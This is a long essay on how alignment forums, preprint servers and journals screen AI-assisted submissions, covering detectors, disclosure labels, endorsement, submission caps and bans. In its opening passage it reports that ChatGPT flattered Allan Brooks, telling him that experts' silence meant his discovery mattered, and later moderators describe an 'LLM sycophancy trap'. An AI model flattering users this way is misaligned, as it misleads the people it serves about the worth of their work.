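A LessWrong user found eggsyntax's guide in the middle of an AI-assisted project and felt crushed and humiliated by how closely the list of signs matched it. But the user believed that the AI had only organised the reasoning, half-decided that the guide didn't apply, and carried on with a constant sense of dread. The experts whom the user contacted never answered, and the user supposed that they were receiving heaps of nonsense that looked just like this work.

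ChatGPT had told Brooks that silence meant his discovery was important, and this user took silence to mean that the experts were overwhelmed. Silence is poor evidence for either conclusion, since busy people ignore both good and bad theories. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* more usefully treats silence as another reason for the theory's author to run a reality check.

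The LessWrong user did not want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, and decided to write a paper for peer review, where experts would have to try in good faith to evaluate it. That may be optimistic, since editors at journals such as the Alignment Journal reject some submissions before any reviewer sees them.

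## What the alignment forums have done

Moderators are the first to screen a theory posted on a forum. They have little time for a thorough review, so since 2025 they have relied heavily on signs that an LLM wrote the text. LessWrong tells rejected authors that it receives AI essays and papers every day, that most don't make very clear arguments, and that the team can't review them all closely.

The moderators began raising their standards before they had a rule on AI text. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* reported an influx of users who were keen to discuss AI but cared less about the site's standards of argument. The moderators also started publishing the posts they rejected, usually with a reason. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, this lets readers search for good posts that were rejected by mistake.

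### A minute for every 50 words

In 2024 the essayist Gwern proposed a rule for LessWrong and similar communities in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. People could post raw AI output as a sample of what a model writes, but they would have to improve any other AI text before posting it. Readers can get a chatbot's unedited opinion by asking it themselves, and Gwern argued that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read.

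LessWrong took a similar approach in March 2025. It barred first-time authors from using any AI text. Established users could use an LLM to help with writing or research if they added significant value and vouched for everything they posted. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, enough time to read the text several times and edit it properly. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

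LessWrong made exceptions for AI text in a labelled section that readers could skip, and for quotations in posts about AI. It also made one for AI agents, which normally needed a human collaborator. An agent could post alone if it had little-known information and a well-considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. LessWrong added that this was most likely to apply to an AI that existed in a single copy, was at or beyond the known frontier, and was unknown to the public. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation in which the chatbot asks its user to contact the world meets none of those conditions.

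Moderators can't see how many minutes an author spent on a text, but they can see its style, so they relied mainly on the style clause. LessWrong later described the result as "a de-facto ban on LLM use", which moderators had applied very inconsistently to existing users and mostly consistently to new ones, who were the least likely to have read the rule.

When moderators rejected a new user's submission, they could attach any of several standard notices. In one, headed "Not obviously not Language Model", they invite users who wrote the text themselves to message the team and convince it that they are real people. Moderators later added a notice about an "LLM sycophancy trap". According to one moderator, about 20 people a day were then saying they were working with an AI on important patterns that didn't make much sense. In the notice on quality, moderators recommend a short post built around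 the user's strongest argument, and ask for good reasoning, new evidence or a new point that builds on earlier discussion.

*created a new ethical framework* shows how such a rejection can look from the author's side. The author, an 18-year-old engineering student, had based an ethical system on "objective truth, set theory mathematics and psychological biology". The student said that the ideas were their own, that AIs such as Claude had done the writing, and that the framework had survived stress tests by the most advanced versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT. The moderators said they rejected the post because LessWrong doesn't accept work that an LLM generated, heavily assisted with or co-wrote. The post was a short, clumsy and apparently human-written note with a link to the framework. Moderators could reasonably have rejected it for containing no argument, but the student can't learn from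 the reason they gave whether the framework is any good.

### Labelled blocks for everyone

In the discussion of the 2025 rule, someone who was evidently involved in screening warned that AI text had become much harder to recognise within a month or two, and that people's ability to spot it might soon fail. A year later, LessWrong gave software a larger role. Under the rule of March 2026, LessWrong requires authors to put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. The rule and the moderators' replies to questions about it draw the line roughly as follows:

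| What happened | Does the text need a block? |
|---|---|
| An LLM wrote the text, even if a person then edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote the text and an LLM substantially revised it | Yes |
| An LLM rewrote several sentences in a row or added paragraphs | Yes |
| A person copied whole phrases from an LLM | Yes |
| An LLM suggested changes to a few scattered sentences | No |
| An LLM transcribed dictation and edited it lightly | No |
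| A person adopted a term that an LLM had suggested | No |
| An LLM found the facts or developed the arguments, and a person wrote the words | No |
| An LLM wrote computer code | No |

LessWrong defines "substantially" only as "We'll know it when we see it." A theory may therefore go unlabeled even if an LLM supplied every argument in it, as long as a person wrote the sentences.

LessWrong already rejected new users' posts automatically if they scored above a threshold on its AI-text detector. In 2026 it lowered the threshold and extended the check to established users, whose posts had until then gone live without review. The detector ignores text inside the blocks, so new users can now post labelled AI text. They gained little from this, because LessWrong warns that a first post made up largely of such blocks is unlikely to be accepted. The change was larger for established users, since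 moderators had seldom checked their posts for AI text.

### Text as testimony

The reasoning behind the blocks draws on an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that people read each other mainly to engage with the thinking behind the words. Someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask what the terms mean, why the author believes the claim and what would change the author's mind, and they can track how often the author is right. In TsviBT's view, the LLMs of 2025 had no such thinking behind their text, so nobody should present that text as if a person had written it.

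In the essay's example, David thinks a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on what Eve told them, David has one witness instead of two, but he can find this out only if he can question them. TsviBT thinks claims in LLM text can't be traced to their source this way, because the text consists of unsourced summaries of what people roughly agree on.

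TsviBT also poses a dilemma for anyone about to post AI text. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know that it is correct. An author who has investigated it could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that an author who has investigated the idea could write something better is the weakest step, because a person can understand a subject well and still write badly about it, particularly in a second language. TsviBT would rather have the bad writing, since a reader may be able to work out what a struggling author meant. TsviBT also concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes the LLM's text.

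LessWrong relies on a narrower version of the argument that doesn't depend on whether LLMs have minds. Its moderators consider it enough that the named author didn't write the words. They compare the problem to plagiarism, which takes credit from someone else and also misinforms readers about what the author believes. A reader may ask why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author may reread the sentence and realize they aren't. LLM editing can cause the same problem, because it adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and the bland style makes the changes easy to miss.

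A commenter on the essay objected that the writer's state of mind matters little for many texts. If a model produces a machine-checked proof and then explains it in ordinary language, readers want to know whether the explanation matches the proof. This objection seems right, and it limits the essay's argument to claims that readers can't easily check. Most grand frameworks consist of such claims. Their terms are new and their predictions are vague, so readers have to ask the author what they mean.

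An author can, however, sincerely believe a worthless theory. Allan Brooks would have vouched for the mathematics that ChatGPT developed with him, and he could have rewritten it in his own words. The testimony argument would give moderators no reason to reject the rewritten version.

In the comments under the 2026 announcement, Raemon partly disagreed with the other moderators and gave a different reason. In Raemon's view, someone who posts a text implicitly vouches that each statement in it is interesting and contributes to a wider conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. Brooks's sincerity would not help under this standard, which requires judgement about what is worth other people's time. Someone who has spent months with a chatbot that praises their work may well have lost that judgement.

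Raemon therefore wanted to discourage AI writing more strongly, and thought that over 75% of LessWrong's users were making a mistake if they gave LLMs a significant part in their writing. Raemon made an exception for people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with at least 100 karma, the site's score from readers' votes. Raemon also worried about inattentive readers, because obviously AI-written posts had reached about 20 karma, and proposed making the blocks of AI text look like quotations so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for its main text.

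### The dictated post

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the internal workings of AI models, raised the most awkward case, his own posts. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his earlier writing and an instruction to preserve his voice, and then edits the result. He read the rule as requiring him to label several popular posts as LLM output, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign that they could ignore the posts. Rather than add it, he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere. He suggested letting authors choose from tags for different levels of AI involvement.

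A moderator replied that a tag such as "50% AI written" would defeat the purpose. LessWrong posts often contain remarks like "I was surprised by X", and a reader of a mixed text can't tell which of these remarks report something a person felt. Nanda then proposed a declaration that the author stood by the content as much as if they had written it unaided. The moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because new users who submitted worthless AI text every day made the same declaration, and even some users with high karma got it wrong, though less often.

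The moderators nevertheless cleared all four posts that Nanda had listed. The posts scored 0.0 on the site's detector, and none read like AI text to the moderators. They said that they hadn't considered dictation when they wrote the rule, and that light editing of a transcript was fine. One of them agreed with Nanda's suggested wording, "text written or dictated by a human". Anyone with a more heavily edited post could ask for permission before publishing it.

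Another user had described the same method, with Claude in place of Gemini, and had noticed no loss of quality two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts. The user later reported that the cleaned-up transcripts were useless on rereading, mostly because the dictation hadn't been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas, and was rewriting everything by hand. This is one person's experience, but it supports the moderators' doubts about how well authors judge their own AI-assisted text.

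After the exchange, enforcement differed from the written rule. The rule concerns how an author produced a text, but the moderators cleared Nanda's posts largely because of how the posts read and scored. An established researcher can also explain an unusual method and get a sympathetic hearing, while a newcomer who works the same way has no popular posts to point to and makes the same declaration as users the moderators have learned to distrust.

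### Complaints from users

In a longer criticism, one user argued that the rule was vague, hard to enforce and bad for the quality of posts. They said LLMs save time on introductions and conclusions, smooth awkward paragraphs and help non-native English speakers. They also argued that honest people would obey the rule while others ignored it, so rule-breakers would write a growing share of the posts. They proposed instead a filter for readers who wanted posts without AI text, and a ban only on texts that nobody had properly reviewed.

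Another user replied that an introduction with no content should not exist. The user added that the site had "no breathalyzer" for human thought, so readers still needed good prose as a clue to good thinking. The critic partly accepted this and suggested that LessWrong record how long people spend editing a draft. This would measure effort more directly than prose does, though someone could inflate the time by leaving a draft open or making trivial edits.

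The complaint about honesty is partly fair when applied to a disclosure rule. It is weaker against automatic rejection, because the software doesn't rely on authors to admit they used AI. But automatic rejection still favours people who know how to disguise AI text over people who paste it in openly.

Some objections came from people whose posts LessWrong had rejected. One of them, who believed that GPT already contained a better model of human psychology than anything in the field, complained that moderators had dismissed the idea because of who wrote the text, without engaging with the argument. The author called this a category error and proposed a separate track for AI-assisted posts. The distinction between authorship and argument is sound, but a separate track would also need willing readers, and the rule exists because there are too few of them.

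Complaints about the design of the blocks show how hard it is to label AI text without stigmatising it. The moderators made the blocks subtle, with a different typeface and small markers at each end, because they feared authors would avoid a conspicuous label. But several readers couldn't tell where the AI text stopped. One commenter liked the subtlety because authors would use the blocks without hesitation, and readers would then know which authors to ignore.

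### The EA Forum's labels

The EA Forum has kept AI text visible and left more of the decision to readers. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) set out the first version on 7 May, which required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. Tremlett and Francis rejected a ban because LLMs help some authors express themselves and some readers do not object to AI text. They also rejected relying on votes alone to sort good posts from bad, because AI text can look worth reading until someone has read it closely, so readers would lose time before they could vote. One user replied that people can skim such posts and downvote them quickly, but this would work only if the posts looked bad at a glance.

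Authors disliked having to open with a disclosure. Some wanted to use the first line for their argument, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that putting a disclosure there implied something was wrong with the post. People might then choose a method that needed no disclosure, even if it made their writing worse. Tremlett acknowledged that the rule was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome, but expected that it would rarely make posts worse.

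Disclosure failed within two months. Some users who had written their own posts, or had used AI only for research, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted AI text that had taken them little effort and opened it by saying they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been settling doubtful cases with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found it "remarkably accurate". They didn't publish error rates, and a detector can easily seem accurate to people who can't otherwise tell who wrote a text.

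Since 3 July 2026 the forum has scanned every post with Pangram and labelled it "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written, or left it unlabelled. Tremlett and Francis chose broad bands in case Pangram's scores are or become unreliable, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can dispute a label with the moderators. They can also see the label before publishing by saving a draft, which is fair to authors whose posts are mislabelled but lets others rephrase AI text until the label disappears.

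Readers of the EA Forum can still see a post that carries the strongest label, whereas LessWrong would automatically reject the same text unless its author had put it in blocks. The EA Forum penalizes posts by making them less visible. Moderators decide whether a newcomer's first post goes on the front page or only on the author's personal blog, and over the past year they have moved more low-quality and off-topic posts to personal blogs. Tremlett and Francis think a fully AI-written post is overwhelmingly likely to be one of these.

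Two users argued over whether the labels are useful to readers. Brad West objected that someone can copy a chatbot's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while an author who has checked every claim and revised an AI draft many times gets one. Nick Laing granted that this was a reasonable view of quality but wanted to know whether a person was speaking, much as a reader would want to know that a research assistant had written half of an article. *midtermist12's quick takes* sided with West and called it a form of gatekeeping to judge writing by how it was produced. West's objection is hard to answer if the aim is only to find sound theories. Laing's interest in hearing from people is legitimate, but it would be an equally good reason to label a brilliant AI-written post.

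Laing also had yet to see a brilliant article that a person and a chatbot had drafted together over several rounds. Another user thought this would make a good challenge and asked which post with more than 200 karma had used AI most. Cotton-Barratt's best example was a short story he had assembled from his own full draft and Claude's rewrite of it. LessWrong users had a stronger candidate in Jan Kulveit, a researcher whose work several of them value and who has credited Claude with writing some of his posts. Good joint writing evidently exists, but the people who want to protect it could name few authors who produce it.

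### How a post reaches the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum has a much older safeguard, which is to base membership on an author's standing with other researchers. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, working professionally on alignment is not enough for membership, even for people who do really good work. The administrators usually wait until several existing members are excited about someone's research. They recommend that would-be members write a lot of good alignment posts on LessWrong and join discussions there.

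Alignment Forum members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. If a member or administrator promotes a newcomer's theory, the newcomer can join the discussion of it there. Newcomers can also submit posts directly for review. A specialist who promotes a post stakes some reputation on its content, which makes promotion closer to peer review than anything a detector does.

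The first route's weakness is that members can promote only what they see. A first post has to get past LessWrong's detector and moderators before members are likely to see it. If it is rejected, the people best able to recognise a sound idea in bad AI prose will see it only if they search the rejected posts, which few busy researchers will do without a reason.

Membership screening has also kept out people who were plainly not cranks. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a researcher who had co-written a review with summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The review appeared on the Alignment Forum under a co-author's account, and the researcher could not answer comments there. The moderators had refused the researcher membership after what the researcher describes as a long and opaque process. The administrators replied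 that part of the request had gone through a team member only loosely involved with the forum, bypassing the usual procedure. The case predates the current wave of AI text and suggests that screening by reputation will also produce mistakes.

### Will the rules block automated research?

The sharpest dispute over LessWrong's 2026 rule concerned work that AI systems may soon do largely by themselves. A user pointed to academics who were producing social-science papers with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out long tasks on a computer, and saw no reason why alignment research should be different. Under the rule, someone who spent weeks guiding an AI to a good alignment result would also have to persuade readers to open a post with the same label as the worst AI text. Persuading readers takes different skills from doing the research, and the people best at the research might also be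 outsiders with no reputation among readers.

The moderator who replied distinguished between research and writing. LessWrong doesn't prohibit research by LLMs, and the moderator was sure that LLMs had done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by Ryan Greenblatt, an established alignment researcher. If an AI produces a valuable result, a human expert can verify it and write it up, or lend it enough reputation to attract readers. The moderator thought that current models could not produce useful alignment research easily enough for this extra step to matter, and that more than 80% of such work would probably come from AI companies first.

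This answer works well for a researcher at a company or anyone with an expert colleague. An outsider may have neither the skill to verify the result nor a contact who would do it. Outsiders would be among the 20% or less that the moderator expected from elsewhere. The claim about current models described those of early 2026, so it needs to be rechecked with each new generation. The moderator accepted that the site would have to rethink a lot if AI systems could do useful alignment research more or less automatically.

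The user's alternatives included a separate category for AI-assisted posts, with a fee in karma, and a credit of trust that authors would lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish. The user also wanted LessWrong to tune its detector to recognise bad posts instead of AI posts. Authors with a record could use the first two options, but first-time authors have no karma for the fee. A detector of bad posts would help newcomers most, but no one knows how to build one. The moderator mainly replied by inviting the user to read the list of rejected posts and consider whether unlabelled AI text would improve the site.

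### What the filters catch

Apart from the Alignment Forum's gate and the moderators' reading of first posts, these rules mostly screen how a post is written and can miss errors in its content. For example, LessWrong's moderators featured an article on solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. A reader later reported that an expert had found its plasma physics "mostly wrong". One moderator at first dismissed the criticism, then tentatively accepted that the article contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its central claim was fine and that objections to the use of LLMs in the research missed the point. The 2026 rule would not have required a label for any of that research, as long as the author wrote the sentences.

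A filter on prose could still improve the average post indirectly. An author who complies honestly has to explain the theory in their own words, and one who can't may discover that they never understood what the chatbot wrote. The extra work will also deter people who were only mildly attached to a theory, though not the most convinced authors. The filter also makes posting harder for a non-native speaker with a sound idea than for a fluent writer with a bad one.

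No forum has published a study of how its rules affected the quality of posts or the number of good newcomers. Two have reported on compliance: LessWrong said it enforced its first policy unevenly, and the EA Forum said authors disclosed either too much or too little. In May 2026, a user who follows the EA Forum closely thought it had no big problem with AI text and gave the moderators some of the credit, but nobody knows what the forum would have looked like without them. Researchers could run a better test using LessWrong's public list of rejected posts. They could take a random sample of posts that the detector had rejected, rewrite them in plain prose, mix them with accepted first posts and ask alignment specialists to judge the ideas without knowing which posts had been rejected.

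## What arXiv, other preprint servers and journals have done

arXiv lets authors use AI in their research if they disclose it and the paper meets its scholarly standards. AI-written prose alone doesn't break its rules, so its measures since October 2025 have mainly concerned the kind of paper, the person who submits it, signs of carelessness and the number of submissions. They affect an amateur with one theory and a professional with many papers very differently.

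| Date | arXiv's rule | Unaffiliated author of one theory | Prolific professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need prior peer review | Shut out until a journal or conference accepts the paper | Has to wait, but knows the route |
| January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer replaces an endorsement | Needed an endorser already | Needs one only in a new subject |
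| May 2026 | One-year ban for unchecked AI output | At risk if a chatbot supplied the references | At risk from careless co-authors as well |
| October 2026 | Two submissions per person per month | Seldom affected | Affected, unless co-authors take turns |

### Position papers

The first rule covers reviews, which survey research, and position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. arXiv will consider such a paper for its computer science section only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it, according to *Attention Authors*, arXiv's announcement of the change. The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof of this and that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it.

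arXiv's explanation was mostly about reviews. Many had become little more than annotated bibliographies, and AI "paper factories" could produce them more easily than almost anything else. Alignment theory is more likely to run into the other half of the rule. An essay arguing that human feedback can never make a superintelligent system safe contains no experiment and perhaps no theorem, so a moderator could well class it as a position paper. An established researcher can send it to a conference and wait a few months for a decision.

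An outsider who tries the Alignment Journal instead may face circular requirements, because the journal takes only papers that are already on arXiv or one of a few similar servers, while arXiv's computer science section takes position papers only after peer review. The author would have to use one of the other servers or persuade moderators in a different arXiv subject that the paper belongs there. The choice of servers has also narrowed. The Center for Open Science's *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps* (2025) announced that a server for work that doesn't fit a specialist server would stop taking new papers that August, although 14 community servers on the same platform stayed open.

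The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers are exempt from the peer-review rule. Authors therefore have a reason to add equations or a small experiment to a paper that is really an argument, and an AI agent can supply both within minutes. Nobody has shown that the rule has had this effect. Submissions to LessWrong also moved towards ordinary-looking experiments, though LessWrong had no such rule.

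### Finding someone to vouch

Jones (2026) reported that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the January 2026 change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. arXiv had first tried a stricter rule in mathematics. Under *Math Endorsement*, its guide for that subject, people receive automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional address and are also registered as an author of a paper that a colleague submitted.

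The change mainly affected students and academics who were posting for the first time or in a new subject, because people without an institutional address already needed an endorser. arXiv would have gained little from it unless a good deal of bad work had been coming from institutional addresses, which is a reason to doubt that amateurs send most of the bad work.

arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to confirm that the paper suits the subject area and that the author knows the basic facts of the field. This should stop someone who has never read any alignment research, but endorsers don't review the paper, so a well-read author with a false theory could pass.

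Finding an endorser is harder. *Math Endorsement* recommends someone the author knows personally, such as a thesis adviser. Authors without such a contact can use a link on the pages of related papers to see who is eligible, then write to those people. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of them at once or to keep asking the same one. To a busy expert, a stranger's request looks much like the warnings Allan Brooks sent, and the expert gains nothing by answering it. Failure to find an endorser is therefore weak evidence against a theory.

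*Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher posted in April, argues that the endorsement requirement puts some people at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had sent arXiv six questions about how it governs endorsement and proposed a provisional route for newcomers, with internal review. According to the letter, arXiv didn't engage with the substance. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

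This is one side's account of the exchange, but the general complaint is reasonable. Endorsement favours people who meet academics, and a disability can keep someone away from the places where that happens. However, the proposed remedy would require a lot of work from arXiv's staff or volunteers, who would have to do the reviewing. arXiv defends endorsement as a check that can grow with the number of submissions, which is possible because it takes moderators almost no work.

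arXiv also points out that people who fail to get an endorsement can post on their own websites or submit to journals. That is less of a consolation in AI than in most fields. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said that having a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment" in computer science. A personal website confers no such status.

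### A year's ban for unchecked output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if it found "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked what an LLM had written. The evidence could be references to papers that don't exist, or the model's remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace the invented numbers in a table. Dietterich reasoned that readers can't trust anything else in such a paper.

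Dietterich announced that, after a ban, authors can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which arXiv would impose that condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and would typically lift it after three accepted papers. He also said that the ban enforces standards arXiv already had. Some scholars thought a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence, while the technology site TNW called it a modest penalty for a serious offence.

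A moderator can confirm that a reference is invented without judging the theory, so invented references are a fair basis for a penalty. But the check catches only carelessness, and someone who has spent months on a false theory and read every line of the paper will pass. A newcomer with a sound idea who trusted a chatbot's bibliography could be banned for a year. Amateurs are probably more exposed to this than specialists, who know the literature well enough to notice an unfamiliar title. Professionals risk being penalized for a coauthor's carelessness, because arXiv normally holds all listed authors responsible if they consented to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

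Accounts differ on whom the ban was meant to stop. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed it as a measure mainly against paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. In a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson wrote that the extra penalty was largely meant to stop "n00bs [newcomers] and bad actors" from repeatedly submitting bad work.

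Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban on a large scale. A study by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson infers from the study that thousands of manuscripts with such references will appear on arXiv every year. To pursue them all, arXiv's staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals, but if they pursued only a few, most authors would run little risk of being penalized.

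arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers and also takes complaints from readers. Sigurðsson acknowledged that such tools soon go out of date, because AI models change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures, so the work of testing and installing them never ends. By July, arXiv's rejection rate had risen, and the number of papers it held back for closer review had risen faster still.

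Richardson's objection is strong if arXiv wants to deter everyone who might submit an unchecked paper. It matters less for the purpose Sigurðsson gave, which is to stop one person from repeatedly sending new versions of a rejected theory, because arXiv has to catch that person only once.

### Two submissions a month

Before October 2026, individual moderators decided when to restrain someone who submitted too much, according to Gault. arXiv now applies the same cap to everyone. It also kept a limit from 2024 of three active submissions at a time. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains how arXiv counts:

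- The two monthly submissions cover all subjects together.
- A rejected paper still counts, because moderators have spent time on it.
- A paper counts only for the person who submits it, and not for the co-authors.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.

In arXiv's announcement, Boboris explains that one person could once produce only so many papers in practice, and moderators restrained people who far exceeded that limit. With AI tools, nobody knows what the limit is now. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors and improves its moderation tools. 闻乐 gives the example of Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human-computer interaction who used an AI tool to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that had never taken place.

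An amateur with a single theory will rarely notice the cap, unless moderators reject two versions in the same month. Professionals who work alone and publish a lot will notice it most, because teams can divide submissions among their members. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way. The cap also leaves plenty of room for total submissions to grow. In Contaldi's figures, the 8,203 mathematics papers of September 2026 had 13,536 distinct authors. If all of them were able to submit, they could send 27,072 papers a month under the cap, more than three times as many as they did.

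Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have to moderate it, when it should depend on how much research people are doing. The limit hurts a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters or anyone with a conference deadline, while a paper mill can avoid it by rotating its submitters. If a small number of authors cause the trouble, as Dietterich says, Avasthi thinks arXiv should act against those authors. Counting rejected papers against the limit also encourages people to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. This matters for unusual theories, although an amateur whose only paper is rejected would still have a second slot.

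Dietterich replies that low-quality submissions already delay good papers by days or weeks, so blameless authors are harmed with or without the cap. arXiv also had a version of the targeted approach, in which moderators restrained heavy submitters one by one. Each of those decisions took a volunteer's time, whereas software can enforce a cap of two automatically. Avasthi has the stronger argument about how long the cap should last, since arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust it but hasn't said what would lead it to lift the limit.

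### The first month under the cap

Even so, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the calendar explains little of the increase. arXiv's submissions have recently been doubling every two years, or growing about 2.9% a month, so October's growth was if anything a little faster than usual.

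A single month is still weak evidence. Researchers may always submit more papers in October than in September, which could be checked against earlier years. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors could not have distorted the comparison by rushing papers in beforehand.

The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap is working, because arXiv's monthly counts seem to leave out rejected papers. If the cap led heavy submitters to drop their worst papers, which moderators would have rejected anyway, moderators would have less to do but the published total would stay the same. Better measures would be the number of support tickets, the number of papers held for review and how long acceptable papers wait. arXiv could also count how many people used to submit more than two papers a month. If there were few, the cap could have had little effect. Contributors to mathematics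 papers averaged only 1.27 papers each in September.

The effect of the earlier rules is also hard to judge. Submissions passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March, after the endorsement change, and kept rising after the bans began in May, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without either measure. None of the published figures separates amateurs from other authors.

### Machines or moderators

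Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check papers. Real research produces raw data, code, version histories and, increasingly, records of what AI tools did and who directed them. ArXiv could quickly accept papers that link to such records and hold those that don't for closer review. Software could also recompute a paper's statistics from the data and test whether the methods support the claims.

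This would suit most experimental work, but a conceptual paper on alignment has no data, so it would always end up in the slow queue with the nonsense papers. The trail may also be easier to fake than Avasthi supposes, since the AI agents in *PseudoBench* produced studies supporting pseudoscience within minutes.

SocArXiv began a pause on AI papers in November 2025, during which its moderators still considered empirical research on AI in society case by case. An amateur's theory of alignment would not have qualified, however good it was. Cohen explains that the pause relieved the moderators and gave SocArXiv time to write a proper policy.

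The policy followed on 8 March 2026. *AI Policy* (2026) moves SocArXiv further from its earlier approach of accepting almost everything. Under it, moderators separate research that advances social science from work that "merely dilutes" it, with much less effort than peer review. Cohen writes that the team will not defer to automated systems or enter a technological arms race. The team aims to be fair but doesn't promise perfect consistency. It is happy for authors to take AI-generated work to aiXiv, a server that accepts papers produced by LLMs.

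Before the policy came out, Cohen doubted that even a disclosure rule would work, since SocArXiv can't verify what authors say about their use of AI. Cohen wrote that chatbots "read the rules we write, and will happily help authors pretend to comply". Honest disclosure is still one of the new policy's aims. The EA Forum's experience with disclosure a few months later confirmed Cohen's doubts.

*AI Policy* lists independent researchers as one of three groups it is meant to help, because they may benefit from clearer signals about why a submission falls short. SocArXiv's moderators say that independent scholars send a disproportionate share of its spam, AI-generated papers and texts that aren't research. This is more direct evidence about who sends bad work than anything arXiv has published, but it is the moderators' impression from reading submissions. SocArXiv has no data on its total submissions,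 so nobody can calculate how much more often it rejects independent scholars than academics.

Relying on human judgment is also easier for a small server. SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before but fewer than nine a day. arXiv's September total comes to about 1,350 a day. SocArXiv's moderators have time to think about a strange paper for a few minutes, which arXiv's often don't.

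### What journal editors turn away

Editors of the Alignment Journal sometimes desk-reject papers, meaning they decline them without sending them to reviewers. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, measured how desk rejection relates to the amount of AI text in a manuscript. According to their editorial, which Carrigan quotes in *Using LLMs to help you write papers*, the desk-rejection rate was nearly 30 percentage points higher for manuscripts with more than 30% AI text than for the rest, a relative increase of 60 to 80%. These figures imply that the editors desk-rejected roughly 70 to 80% of the manuscripts with more than 30% AI text and 40 to 50% of the rest.

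The editors think they usually didn't recognise the text as AI-written and just judged the papers to be worse. If so, this agrees with what Kusumegi and colleagues found about complex AI-assisted prose. Manuscripts with 15 to 30% AI text did slightly better than average, so moderate use seems to do no harm and may help. The figures can't show that AI made the other papers bad, because authors who are in a hurry or have little to report may use it most. The manuscripts were also in management research, so the findings may not apply to alignment theory.

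Of the manuscripts with at least 70% AI text, 3.2% received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with more than three times that share of manuscripts with little AI text. Specialists therefore saw something worth developing in about one in 30 of the mostly AI-written papers, though an invitation isn't an acceptance. An automatic filter like LessWrong's would probably have rejected all of those papers before anyone read them.

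## What philosophy of science offers for telling good theories from bad

Detectors, endorsement rules and submission caps can reduce a moderator's workload, but they don't assess theories. Philosophers have long looked for a general way to do part of that assessment, which is to tell science from non-science. They call this the demarcation problem. A working criterion would help moderators because they could apply it to the theory itself and treat every author alike.

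To compare the proposals, suppose someone spends four months with a chatbot and submits a "coherence theory" of alignment. It defines an AI system's coherence as C = R/D, where R is the "resonance" between the system and its user and D is the system's "drift". The author claims that a system with C above 1 can't deceive its user, however capable it becomes, but gives no way to measure R or D. The evidence is 40 transcripts in which a chatbot became more candid as the conversation went on. When a model lies, the author concludes that its coherence must have fallen below 1.

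A useful criterion should separate the coherence theory from two accepted ideas. One is the philosophical argument, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a machine much more intelligent than people could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they might be unable to stop it. The other is reward hacking, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### What a theory rules out

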